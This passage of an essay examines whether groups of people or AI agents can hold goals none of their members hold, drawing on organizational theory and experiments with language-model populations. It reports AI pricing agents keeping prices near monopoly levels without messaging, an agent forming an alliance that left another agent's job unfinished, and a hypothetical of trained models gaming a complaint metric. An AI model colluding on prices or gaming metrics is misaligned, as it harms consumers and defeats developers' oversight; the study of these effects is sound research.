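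Perrow argued that these decisions tend to fall to whoever handles the organization's most pressing task, which may be raising capital, winning acceptance from the community, finding skilled people, or coordinating their work. His main example was the nonprofit general hospital. Trustees had the most power when money and public support were the main difficulty, doctors gained power as medicine became more technical, and administrators gained it as coordination became harder. A hospital run by its doctors might reach high technical standards but neglect prevention and the poor.

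The pattern comes from comparing cases, so it is suggestive, not a tested law. An operative goal can survive many changes of circumstance, but according to Perrow the people in power usually hold it, so it isn't the organization's alone.

This process doesn't require ambition. Suppose only one agent in a team of coding agents can run tests, and the tests are slow. That agent's rule for ordering the queue will largely decide which features the team finishes, regardless of any instructions about building a good product. If the rule puts short tests first, the team will finish small features and leave large ones waiting, even though no agent prefers small features. A developer would have to look at how the team spent its time to discover this. The bias toward small features would still be an unintended outcome rather than a goal, unless the team restored it after someone changed the queue.

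### Rewards for the wrong thing

An organization can also reward its members for something other than what it hopes for. The management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). In one, an insurance company wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Patients complained about underpayments but usually not about overpayments. Doctors' statements were often unclear, and asking for clarification slowed the clerks down, who were also measured on speed. New clerks soon learned to pay the larger amount when in doubt.

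The clerks shared the goal of keeping clean records, and overpayment was a side effect of it. Someone who looked only at the payments might conclude that the company was trying to give money away. Counting overpayments as errors would probably end them quickly, because the clerks had no interest in overpaying.

Kerr's evidence is mostly examples, but economists who study incentives have reached similar conclusions. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes Bengt Holmström, who concluded after 25 years of work on the subject that strong financial incentives inside firms "can be very dysfunctional".

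The clerks responded to the measures because they cared about their jobs. AI agents can respond the same way without caring about jobs, since developers often train them by rewarding some behaviors and not others. The effect may even be stronger in AI agents, because an honest clerk might refuse to overpay, while a model trained only to keep complaints low would have no such reason to refuse.

A bad reward normally gives each agent the wrong goal, and testing the agents individually could reveal this. It would give the group a goal of its own only if different agents' rewards fitted together, as they do in the actor–critic pair.

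### Constraints and bargains

In *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), Simon doubted that most decisions have a single goal. His example was finding the cheapest diet that contains enough calories, vitamins and minerals. We would normally call low cost the goal and nutrition a constraint, but we could also fix the budget and look for the most nutritious diet. Simon therefore suggested treating the whole set of requirements as the goal. In an organization, different departments contribute different requirements, and the organization's actions have to satisfy them all.

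An AI team could easily work this way. Suppose one agent rejects suppliers that take more than three days to deliver, another rejects prices above $10, and a third rejects firms without a security certificate. If only one firm meets all three requirements, the team will keep returning to it, even after a strike or a lost order, and may look attached to it. That apparent attachment will disappear once a second firm qualifies, but the team will still apply all three requirements, even though each agent holds only one.

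The combination can pass the two-part test, but only weakly, because each part of it belongs to some agent. It doesn't depend on human motives, and specialist AI agents that can each block a decision would produce it as easily as departments do.

Richard Cyert and James March gave conflict a larger role in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They wrote, as quoted by Gibbons, that individual people have goals and "collectivities of people do not". They saw a firm as a coalition whose members never fully agree. Managers hold it together with side payments, which can be money or authority but are often commitments about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins a majority of the faculty by promising to favor strategy and organizations over finance and accounting, which also determines what kind of school it will be.

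Cyert and March also noticed that firms deal with conflicting goals one at a time. A factory may keep production steady for a while and then disrupt it to satisfy customers. Its behavior looks purposeful in each period, but the whole sequence may not fit any consistent set of preferences.

Their evidence came from close studies of decisions in firms and from computer models of those decisions. A model of pricing in a department store, built from the store's own simple rules, predicted 188 of 197 ordinary prices to the penny without assuming that the department was looking for the most profitable price. An organization's decisions can thus be very predictable even though nothing in the organization is working out the best result.

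A goal that comes from a bargain belongs to the people who made the bargain as long as they are there to defend it, but the case is harder after they leave. Suppose the dean and all the professors who supported the deal have retired, but the hiring plan still reserves posts for strategy. The budget office funds whatever the plan lists, the hiring committee fills the funded posts, and the timetable office assigns courses to whoever is there. When one donor withdraws, the budget office moves money from elsewhere. The school could go on favoring strategy even if nobody there cared about it. But if one administrator starts looking for new ways to save the plan, that person holds the goal.

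Turnover is much faster among AI agents, which may work for an hour and leave only their notes to the next agent. An entry in a shared file can outlast every agent that knew the reason for it, and later agents may treat it as settled. But a developer can read the file and delete the entry, which is easier than finding and changing a faculty's habits.

### Firms that survive without aiming at profit

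Most economic models assume that firms maximize profits with full knowledge of their technology and prices (Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007). Critics objected that managers don't know enough to do this. Armen Alchian replied in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that they don't have to, because firms that make losses disappear and the survivors are those that made money, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

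Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023) uses Alchian's illustration of thousands of travelers who leave Chicago by randomly chosen roads. Only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where cars will still be moving later, even though the travelers don't know. If the gas moves to another road, cars stranded there can start again, so the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveler has changed course.

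This comes closer to meeting the two-part test than most of the other cases. The traffic that is still moving keeps ending up where the fuel is, although none of the travelers is looking for fuel. But this happens only if some travelers are already on the road with fuel. If the fuel moves to an empty road, everyone stops, because the group cannot search for it.

Real firms search for profit by copying successful rivals and trying new methods, and Alchian added this behavior to the argument. It makes an industry better at finding profits when conditions change, which helps the industry pass the first part of the test. But firms that imitate and experiment to make money are pursuing profit themselves, so the industry fails the second part, which requires that no member hold the goal.

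Alchian required only positive profits for survival, so a wasteful firm can last for years if its rivals are no better. Econlib goes further than this when it describes the surviving firms as ones that came close to maximizing profits. Sidney Winter added in the 1960s that selection works only if successful firms keep doing what made them successful, and firms often forget or change their methods.

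AI agents meet Winter's condition much better than firms do, because a developer can copy a successful agent exactly. Selection can also be much faster. A company could try hundreds of agent teams in a day, keep the ones that sell the most, and repeat this every day. After a month, the teams might rely on a sales tactic that nobody wrote into their instructions. If the company banned that tactic, further rounds of selection could produce another.

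Whether this counts as a group's own goal depends on what we include in the group. The company chose sales as the measure, so the process as a whole serves the company's goal. A single surviving team may have only a fixed habit, and further tests would be needed to show whether it could change tactics without more selection. Teams of identical agents also provide little variation to select from unless their instructions or tools differ.

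### Discussion that makes groups more extreme

Experiments give stronger evidence about small groups. In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, gave management students stories about risky choices, such as whether an engineer should leave a secure job for a better-paid one at a new company that might fail. Each student named the lowest chance of success at which the risk would be worth taking. The students then discussed each story in small groups and agreed on an answer. On average, the groups accepted worse odds than their members had accepted alone.

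Some stories made groups more cautious instead. More generally, discussion tends to move a group further in the direction it already leaned, an effect now called group polarization. In *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes* (1969), Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found that French secondary-school students who liked President de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him, and that their dislike of Americans also grew with discussion.

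One early explanation was that people take more risks when others share the blame. Some AI teams may show a similar diffusion of responsibility, but it can't explain why some groups become more cautious. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments found support for two other causes. In a group that leans one way, people mostly hear new arguments for that side, and they also like to hold the group's view at least as strongly as the people around them. He found that the arguments had the larger effect.

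Later studies repeated the result outside the laboratory. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had residents of a liberal city and a conservative city in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in separate groups. The liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, including in the answers people gave privately afterward.

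Those private answers are evidence against a separate group goal, because they show that the members themselves had changed their minds. The experiments also measured opinions and did not test whether a group would overcome obstacles to act on them. They still matter for testing because they show members picking up views from one another, which testing each member in isolation would miss.

Copies of one AI model start with the same leanings, which should make polarization more likely, but they may have fewer new arguments to offer one another and less reason to impress their peers. Experiments have found moral shifts in groups of language models, so neither difference rules out polarization.

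### Organizations without a coherent goal

Many organizations may be too disorderly to have goals at all. Drawing on studies of universities, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) described "organized anarchies" in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*. These organizations have inconsistent preferences, which they often discover by acting. They don't understand their own methods well, and the people who take part in a decision keep changing.

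Cohen and colleagues compared each occasion for choosing to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have. Problems, solutions, people and occasions for choosing arrive fairly independently, so a decision depends heavily on which of them happen to arrive at the same time. The supporters of a computer, for example, may be looking for a problem it could solve. A meeting about office space can turn into an argument about promotions because the people who care about promotions happen to be there.

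They turned the idea into a computer simulation with ten decision makers, ten choices and twenty problems over twenty time periods. A choice is made once people have spent enough energy on it to deal with every problem attached to it. In each period, people and problems move to the available choice that seems closest to completion. The organization has 3.3 units of useful energy per period. Under the heaviest load, each problem needs 3.3 units, so the organization can solve at most one problem per period, and only if it wastes no energy.

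In one simulation of an organization, people and problems tended to follow one another from choice to choice. The organization often made a decision before any problem had become attached to it, or after the problems had moved to other choices. Solving problems was usually not the most common way of reaching a decision. An outsider who saw only the decisions could easily assume that the organization was following a plan.

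In *Organizations as Action Generators*, William Starbuck (1983) argued that organizations mostly act without reflection and then come up with problems and successes that justify what they did. If so, the goals in a strategy document may be explanations that people wrote afterward.

These arguments are a good reason not to conclude that an organization has a goal just because its past decisions fit one, but they don't show that no organization has a goal. The simulation shows what would follow from a few simple rules, and Cohen and colleagues said their account would describe part of what almost any organization does, but not all of it.

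AI teams share some of this disorder. Agents may join a task halfway through, and an agent with a particular tool may look for places to use it. But attention is less scarce when a developer can add more copies of an agent, and a shared record can keep a problem linked to the decision it concerns. After a team finishes, a developer may ask one agent to summarize the work, and the summary may explain choices with reasons that played no part in making them.

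## Experiments on conventions and discussion among language models

Researchers can study a group of language models more closely than they could study a political party. They can run the same group hundreds of times, change one detail, and test what each member would do alone. The experiments below use simple tasks, such as agreeing on a name, choosing between two options or judging a moral dilemma.

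### A convention that no agent was aiming for

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five rounds. Its prompt included an instruction to maximize its own points but no mention that it belonged to a group.

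All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model, the group settled on a single letter. Groups running Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within about 15 rounds of the whole population, and those running Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly as groups of 24, and agents could also agree when they had 26 names to choose from.

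Once everyone used the same letter, every round was a match, so all the agents gained from the convention. But each agent was only trying to match its current partner.

The social scientists Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg questioned this because naming games appear in models' training data, so models may recognize the game and reproduce the outcome they learned. In that case, consensus might be a goal that the members shared. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked several models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. Every model answered that it was playing against one player. The models also recommended keeping the first letter that matched, which would have left different pairs settled on different letters. Agents that understood the game this way seem unlikely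 to have been aiming for a group-wide convention.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that in a similar game with open-weight models (which anyone can download), the agents seemed to agree without negotiating, apparently because they all saw the names in the same order and favored the same ones. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already randomized the order for every agent in every round, so their agents couldn't have relied on a shared order to agree.

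### How memory creates a bias

Some letters became the convention more often than others, and these letters differed between models. Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown no significant preference on their first move, before they had any memory. This comparison is weak because 20 runs with Llama 2 and 27 with Claude were spread over ten letters. A game with only two letters, Q and M, shows more clearly what happened.

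With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically no different from a coin toss. In the second round it nearly always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't, and it still chose M about half the time. In the third round it chose M 56% of the time. The extra preference comes from how the model reacts to mixed experience:

| First two rounds | Agent that started with Q | Agent that started with M |
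|---|---|---|
| Failed, switched letters, failed again | goes back to Q 45% of the time | goes back to M 85% of the time |
| Matched, kept the letter, then failed | switches to M 94% of the time | switches to Q 84% of the time |

If the model treated the letters alike, the two percentages in each row would be equal. Both differences favor M. Agents with mixed experience therefore say M slightly more often than unbiased agents would, so their partners encounter and match on M more often. Those matches fill more memories with M, until everyone uses it.

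A skeptic can say that the members had this bias all along, as a disposition that depended on their history, so testing them with an empty memory couldn't reveal it. The best evidence for this comes from some of the same researchers, in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). They used pairs of words and a memory of five rounds, which allows 1,365 different memories. For each memory, they measured how likely a single model was to say each word. They then simulated whole groups from these probabilities without running the models again, and the results closely matched groups of real models. So the group's behavior depends on nothing beyond the members' reactions and the chance of who meets whom.

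The result depends on the size of the group as well as on how its members react. In a study by Flint and colleagues, simulated GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African". Groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of 100 98%, and groups of 1,000 practically always, although the agents reacted to any given memory in the same way whatever the group's size. Interaction can even reverse a preference. Llama 3.1 agents leaned toward "straight" over "gay" on their first move, but groups of six or more favored "gay".

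The skeptic is right about where the bias comes from, but this doesn't mean that any member wants the outcome. An agent that says M after two failures is still trying to match its partner and has no preference between a population that uses M and one that uses Q. The bias toward M therefore plausibly meets the second condition of the two-part test. It also fits the functionalists' view that a group's attitude can depend on its members' whole sets of dispositions without matching any one of them. A developer could discover the bias without running a large group, by giving one agent many invented histories and simulating the rest.

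### The pull of the majority

In the naming game, agents learn about the group only through their partners. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) instead showed each agent what all the others had chosen. (*Science Advances* published the paper under a slightly different title in August 2026.) The agents had to pick one of two meaningless options, such as the letters k and z. A program selected one agent at a time, gave it a list of the others' choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and received no reward, and nobody told them to agree.

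Most of the ten models tended to follow the majority. Let m be the lead of option A, meaning its supporters minus B's supporters, divided by the size of the group. The chance that an agent chooses A is then roughly

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β is the majority force. Suppose 60 of 100 agents support A, so m is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent chooses A about 55% of the time, which is less than A's current share, so the lead tends to shrink. If β is 3, the agent chooses A about 77% of the time and the lead tends to grow. The dividing line is β = 1. The same formula describes how atoms in a simple model of a magnet line up with one another.

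A lasting majority is easier to get than unanimity, because a few agents may keep straying. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that for quick unanimity β has to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Meanwhile, β falls in most models as the group grows. The two meet at a critical size, beyond which the expected time to reach unanimity rises exponentially:

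| Model | Group size at which consensus fails |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no limit found up to 1,000 |

Weaker models were worse at agreeing. In groups of 50, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku didn't reach unanimity in any of 20 runs. For comparison, informal human groups grow to about 150 to 300 people.

Developers have since replaced the models in this study and in Flint Ashery and colleagues' original one, so the limits on group size may no longer apply. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement with newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 identified the majority without error at every group size tested. DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9, which by the formula should keep roughly 97% of even a very large group on one side. Itkin counts that as consensus, a looser standard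 than unanimity.

To find the cause of the limit, Itkin gave GPT-4o the exact number of supporters on each side as well as the list, and its majority force no longer fell with group size. This suggests that GPT-4o had been misreading slim majorities in long lists. But De Marzo and colleagues had found that models could count such lists well at any length, and Itkin found that GPT-4o could identify the more common option. The problem seems to arise when a model has to find the majority and choose an option in a single step.

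These groups don't favor either option, because the researchers kept swapping the two names at random to cancel any preference. A group ends up with whichever option happens to get ahead. It reliably approaches only agreement, and every member already tends to follow the majority, so if that tendency counts as a goal, the members share it. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

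### Moral judgments after a discussion

Agents can also influence one another with arguments. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas and asked them to rate how acceptable an action was from 1 to 7. Some agents answered alone, while others discussed the dilemma with one or two copies of themselves for six rounds and then gave a private rating.

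Discussion made the agents more utilitarian, meaning more willing to accept harm to a few to benefit many. The change appeared in personal dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to his death to save five, but was not significant in impersonal ones, such as whether to flip a switch with the same result. In personal dilemmas, discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. For example, if a lone agent had a 50% chance of rating the harm above 4, an agent in a group would have about a 64% chance. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly.

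The effect varied a lot between models:

| Model | Odds of a higher rating in a group, compared with alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 5.2 times |
| Qwen3 | 3.4 times |
| Llama 3.3 | 2.2 times |
| QwQ | 2.0 times |
| Qwen2.5 | 2.0 times |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 times, and significant only in groups of three |

Groups of people shift in the same direction. Keshmirian and colleagues cite research that attributes this to greater sensitivity to consequences, but they argue that the models mostly change for other reasons. GPT-4.1, for instance, became more willing to break a moral rule when the benefit was large. Discussion made five of the six models agree more with statements that endorse harming some people to help others. The paper reports an overall increase in impartiality, but most of its figures for individual models are negative. The evidence for the shift is therefore stronger than the evidence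 for its causes.

In one sample discussion, about a parent forced by an enemy to choose between two children, the successive ratings were 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. Each agent praised the other's last point and went a little further, until they agreed. They had instructions to work toward a consensus, so some of this convergence was part of the task. The agents who worked alone wrote only one answer each, so part of the shift might come from thinking for longer rather than from the other agents' influence.

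The wording of a question can affect a model's answers as much as being in a group does. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found that GPT-4o gave few utilitarian answers to a well-known trolley dilemma when the question was "Should I...?", mainly because it refused to give advice. When Himmelreich asked whether the action was morally permissible, all four models tested gave mostly utilitarian answers. The study tested models individually, but its results are a reason to repeat the group experiment with several wordings.

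Newer experiments outside ethics also find strong conformity. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) started groups of models with the beliefs of real participants in a logic exercise, and the models ended with identical answers more often than the people had. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), agents in groups of three followed a harmful lead between 60% and 80% of the time, depending on the task, and groups of five did no better overall.

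None of this amounts to a goal of the group's own. A rating on a scale isn't an outcome that anyone tries to bring about, and Keshmirian and colleagues gave the groups no way to act on their verdicts. The agents also came to hold the more utilitarian view individually, much as people's own views shift after group polarization.

### Whether a population that resists change has a goal

Conventions and majorities can be hard to dislodge, which could be a sign that the population is steering toward them. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this in the two-letter game. They started with a group in which every agent remembered only successful rounds with the same letter, then added a committed minority of agents that always said the other letter.

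In similar experiments with people, a minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. Among the models, the threshold depended on the model and on which letter the group was using. Llama 3 agents switched from their weaker letter to the stronger one when only 2% of the group, one agent in 48, was committed to the stronger one. A Llama 2 group kept its letter until 67% of its agents were committed to the other. Llama 3.1 groups switched from their weaker letter to the stronger one without any committed agents.

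That last result looks the most like steering, but it can be explained without it. Llama 3.1 agents have no significant preference on their first move, yet the population reaches the same letter from a mixed start and from a complete consensus on the other letter. A marble also rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any point on the side. As long as an agent occasionally tries the stronger letter and reacts to mixed experience as in the table above, the population will drift toward that letter, even if nothing in the population detects that the weaker letter is in use and responds to it.

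A later study makes the difference between stability and pursuit easier to see. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the meaningless letters with 100 pairs of real opinions, such as mandatory or voluntary voting, and tested nine models. Models often lean toward one opinion, so the formula needs another number, the bias h:

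P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Suppose β is 2 and the bias h is 0.2, so agents lean toward A. If opinion is evenly split, an agent chooses A about 69% of the time. But if nine in ten of the others support B, m is −0.8, and the agent chooses A only about 8% of the time. The majority for B then sustains itself even though every agent leans toward A. With a bias of 0.3, the majority would shrink until the group switched to A.

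De Marzo and colleagues call such a self-sustaining majority collective misalignment, meaning that the group has settled on the opposite of what it would choose if it started evenly split. This needn't be harmful. It was possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini model and 30% with GPT-5 mini.

The researchers then added stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to groups of 50 Gemma agents. Without stubborn agents, a group that started evenly split came to prefer classifying people by gender self-identification to classifying them by biological sex. After 35 stubborn agents joined on the other side, the group switched, and it kept its new view when they left. On energy, the group preferred renewable sources to fossil fuels. It switched only after 225 stubborn agents joined, and it returned to its original view as soon as they left.

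The energy group returned to its position after a very large disturbance, so it comes closer to meeting the first condition of the test, but it fails the second because its members favored renewable energy anyway. The other group held a position that its members leaned against, but it would have held the opposite position just as firmly if its history had been different. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis, and magnets show it too. The agents had no memory, so only the list of current opinions kept the group in its position.

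The theater's agents also relied on a shared record, but they brought musicals back in several different ways. All an agent in these experiments can do is name one of the options. A population that was pursuing an outcome would have had no second way to reach it, so the experiments can't show whether a population was pursuing an outcome or was just stable. They also don't rule out that agents with more freedom would behave differently.

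Some populations are unstable. Flint and colleagues found that large groups of Llama 3.1 agents never settled on "less" or "more", because the agents' reactions pushed the group away from both. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) continued such games for up to 100,000 rounds on different networks, and again some pairs of words produced no convention. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), where each of 16 agents interacted with only three neighbors, groups could agree or fragment. Whether a convention lasts depends on the word, the model and who talks to whom, as one would expect if stability were a side effect of many small reactions.

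A group's willingness to accept a loss to keep an outcome, which suggested a group goal in the previous sections, would be misleading evidence here. Suppose an experimenter cuts the reward for matching on M from 100 points to 80. A population that already uses M may well keep it without pursuing it as a goal, because any agent that switches alone will stop matching its partners and lose points.

A better experiment would start from an even split, give a smaller reward for M, and test whether the population still settled on M. It could also give the agents more than one way to act, for example by letting them send short messages and choose their partners. The experimenter could then garble half of the messages that contain an M. A population that was merely stable would probably drift to Q as M stopped producing matches. It would be much better evidence that the population was steering toward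 M if the agents began spelling out the letter or avoiding partners who used Q, even when switching to Q would have brought them a larger reward.

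## Experiments on prices and shared resources

In the naming game, every agent gained when the group agreed. Competing sellers can gain at each other's expense, but in many experiments AI pricing agents end up charging high prices together, as a cartel would. The group behaves as if it were seeking the sellers' combined profit, although each agent is instructed to seek only its own.

### How repeated play can keep prices high

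Suppose two AI agents set the daily prices of rival parking lots at an airport. Each can charge $20 or $15, and an agent's profit for the day depends on both prices:

| | Rival charges $20 | Rival charges $15 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent charges $20 | $600 | $100 |
| Agent charges $15 | $1,000 | $300 |

On any single day an agent earns more by charging $15, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the agents met only once, both would probably charge $15 and earn $300 each. But they meet every day. Suppose each charges $20 until the other cuts its price, and then charges $15 from then on. An agent that cuts its price earns $400 more on the first day, and $300 less on every day after that, than if both had kept charging $20.

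Whether the cut pays depends on how patient the agent is. Let the discount factor δ be the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow. Staying at $20 is worth 600/(1 − δ) in total, and cutting the price is worth 1,000 + 300δ/(1 − δ). Staying is at least as good if

δ ≥ 4/7, or about 0.57.

Each agent only has to expect that a price cut will start a price war; the agents don't have to make an agreement or even exchange a message. However, two agents that always charge $15 also have no reason to change, so the theory doesn't predict which price a particular pair will reach.

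Economists compare the prices in these experiments with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, $15 here, neither seller could earn more that day by changing its price while the other's stayed the same. The monopoly price, $20 here, gives the sellers the highest combined profit.

### Learning programs that answer price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs started with no knowledge of the market. Each kept a table of estimates Q(s, p), where s is the pair of prices from the previous round and Q is the long-run profit it expects from charging p next. After each round, a program updated one entry:

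new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the new situation)

The number α controls how quickly new experience replaces old. This method, called Q-learning, is slow, and the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. They chose prices at random at first, then relied more and more on their tables.

To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues calculated how far profits had moved from the competitive level toward the monopoly level:

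Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

With two identical sellers, Δ was between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on how the programs learned. In one version of the experiment, Δ fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might not have learned that undercutting is profitable. So the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price to about 1.54 in the next round, and prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the long-run profit of the program that made it by 3% to 4% on average. Programs without memory of past prices, which couldn't respond to a cut, earned little more than competitive profits.

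In 92% of sessions, the two programs returned to their usual high prices from every one of the 225 possible pairs of prices. Calvano and colleagues argue that this reflects punishment rather than a simple drift back to stable prices, because after a small forced cut, both programs went below the cut price before raising their prices again.

Some of this apparent punishment may be ordinary competition. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the most profitable one-round reply to a price of 1.74 is about 1.59, so a program could respond to a small cut by pricing well below it simply to maximize that round's profit. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, found that such replies account for a third to a half of the apparent punishment in a forced-cut test when the rival can see the cut. After they subtracted this part, their test for learned punishment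 was inconclusive.

Prices may also recover without the agents planning it. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), learning agents punish a price cut for one round and then match each other's prices. When both have charged the same low price, each responds with a slightly higher one, until prices return to their level before the cut. The agents' memory is too short to keep track of a punishment, so each step depends only on recent prices.

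### Language models that set prices

Q-learning programs need long training, which makes them awkward for a real shop to use, but a language model can start setting prices from a few lines of instructions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. Each agent saw up to 100 past rounds and could leave notes for itself, but it couldn't send messages to its rival. Each agent's instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or price wars.

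The researchers tested two sets of instructions, running each 21 times. One included an instruction not to do anything to "undermine profitability", and the other included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices averaged 1.69 with the reminder. They were substantially higher with the profit instruction, occasionally above the monopoly price, and combined profits came close to the monopoly level. A firm could easily choose either wording without meaning to collude.

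Judging by their notes, the agents may have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of the 42 runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose its price again. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, while sentences recommending undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Both effects are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

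The agents also reacted mildly to each other's prices. Under the profit instruction, when one agent's price was 0.10 lower, the other's price in the next round was about 0.01 lower. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment, but the learning programs reacted far more strongly.

Newer models still charge high prices in this market. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit instruction. Prices averaged 1.79, and profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

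Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers instead of the wording. They used a DeepSeek model and told each agent how much to value future profit. A patient agent had a discount factor of 0.95 and a short-sighted one had a discount factor of 0. Each result below is an average of ten runs:

| Sellers | Price above the two-seller competitive level |
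|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents, one unable to see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results mostly fit the parking example. Sellers keep prices high only if they care about the future and can see when a rival cuts its price. One of the patient agents explained its price of $1.79 as "avoiding a potential price war". But the instructions must state patience quite strongly to make a difference. When Fish and colleagues only told GPT-4 agents that profit is better earlier than later, prices stayed at about $1.69.

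Profits also differ between models. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, used the same profit score as Calvano and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 with two sellers and 0.36 with three, while GPT-5 scored 0.56 and 0.27. Most of the small open models scored below zero, which means they competed so hard that they earned less than competitive profits.

Prices can be high even when one seller takes most of the profit. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) describes a run in which one agent priced just below its two rivals and took 89% of the profit. In another run, four agents failed to hold a high price at first, but from round 74 all of them charged the maximum and split the profit equally. These single runs show that both outcomes are possible, but not how common they are. The paper concludes that high prices last when agents expect to earn more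 by preserving them than by undercutting.

### Sellers that can talk, and an alliance over computing time

Real agents may be able to send each other messages. Huang, Jiang and colleagues allowed this in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which the machine-learning conference ICML lists as *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. Three agents sold identical goods that cost them 10 each and could message one another over ten rounds. The seller with the lowest price won the sale.

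| Instructions | Runs with collusion-like prices |
|---|---|
| Maximize total profit | 1 of 5 |
| Also value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| Also be a patient, reward-seeking character | 3 of 5 |

With so few runs, even the difference between none and three could be chance. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusive if prices rose over time or stayed at 15 or more. Their formal definition of collusion also requires that undercutting be unprofitable in the long run, but they didn't test this by forcing a seller to cut its price.

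A second experiment gives a more direct example of an alliance forming. Agents A, B and C each had to run a job on one shared processor, with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours were cheap, and after that none of the agents could afford a second stage. If they took turns, their first stages would use 18 of the cheap hours and none of them would finish. But an agent that had just completed a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue.

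In four of six runs, A used this power after its first stage. It always helped C, never B, which was already next in line. When helping was free, A and C tended to promote each other until they had used all 20 cheap hours. A and C finished their jobs, but B didn't. In some runs A wrote that it was "creating an ally", and in others that it could disrupt its competitors at no cost to itself.

When promoting another agent cost $80, the alliance between A and C lasted only as long as it was useful to A. C helped A finish, but A then had nothing more to gain and didn't pay to help C, which completed only its first stage. If the pair had been pursuing a goal of its own, we would expect some effort to get both jobs done.

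### Agents that exhaust a common resource

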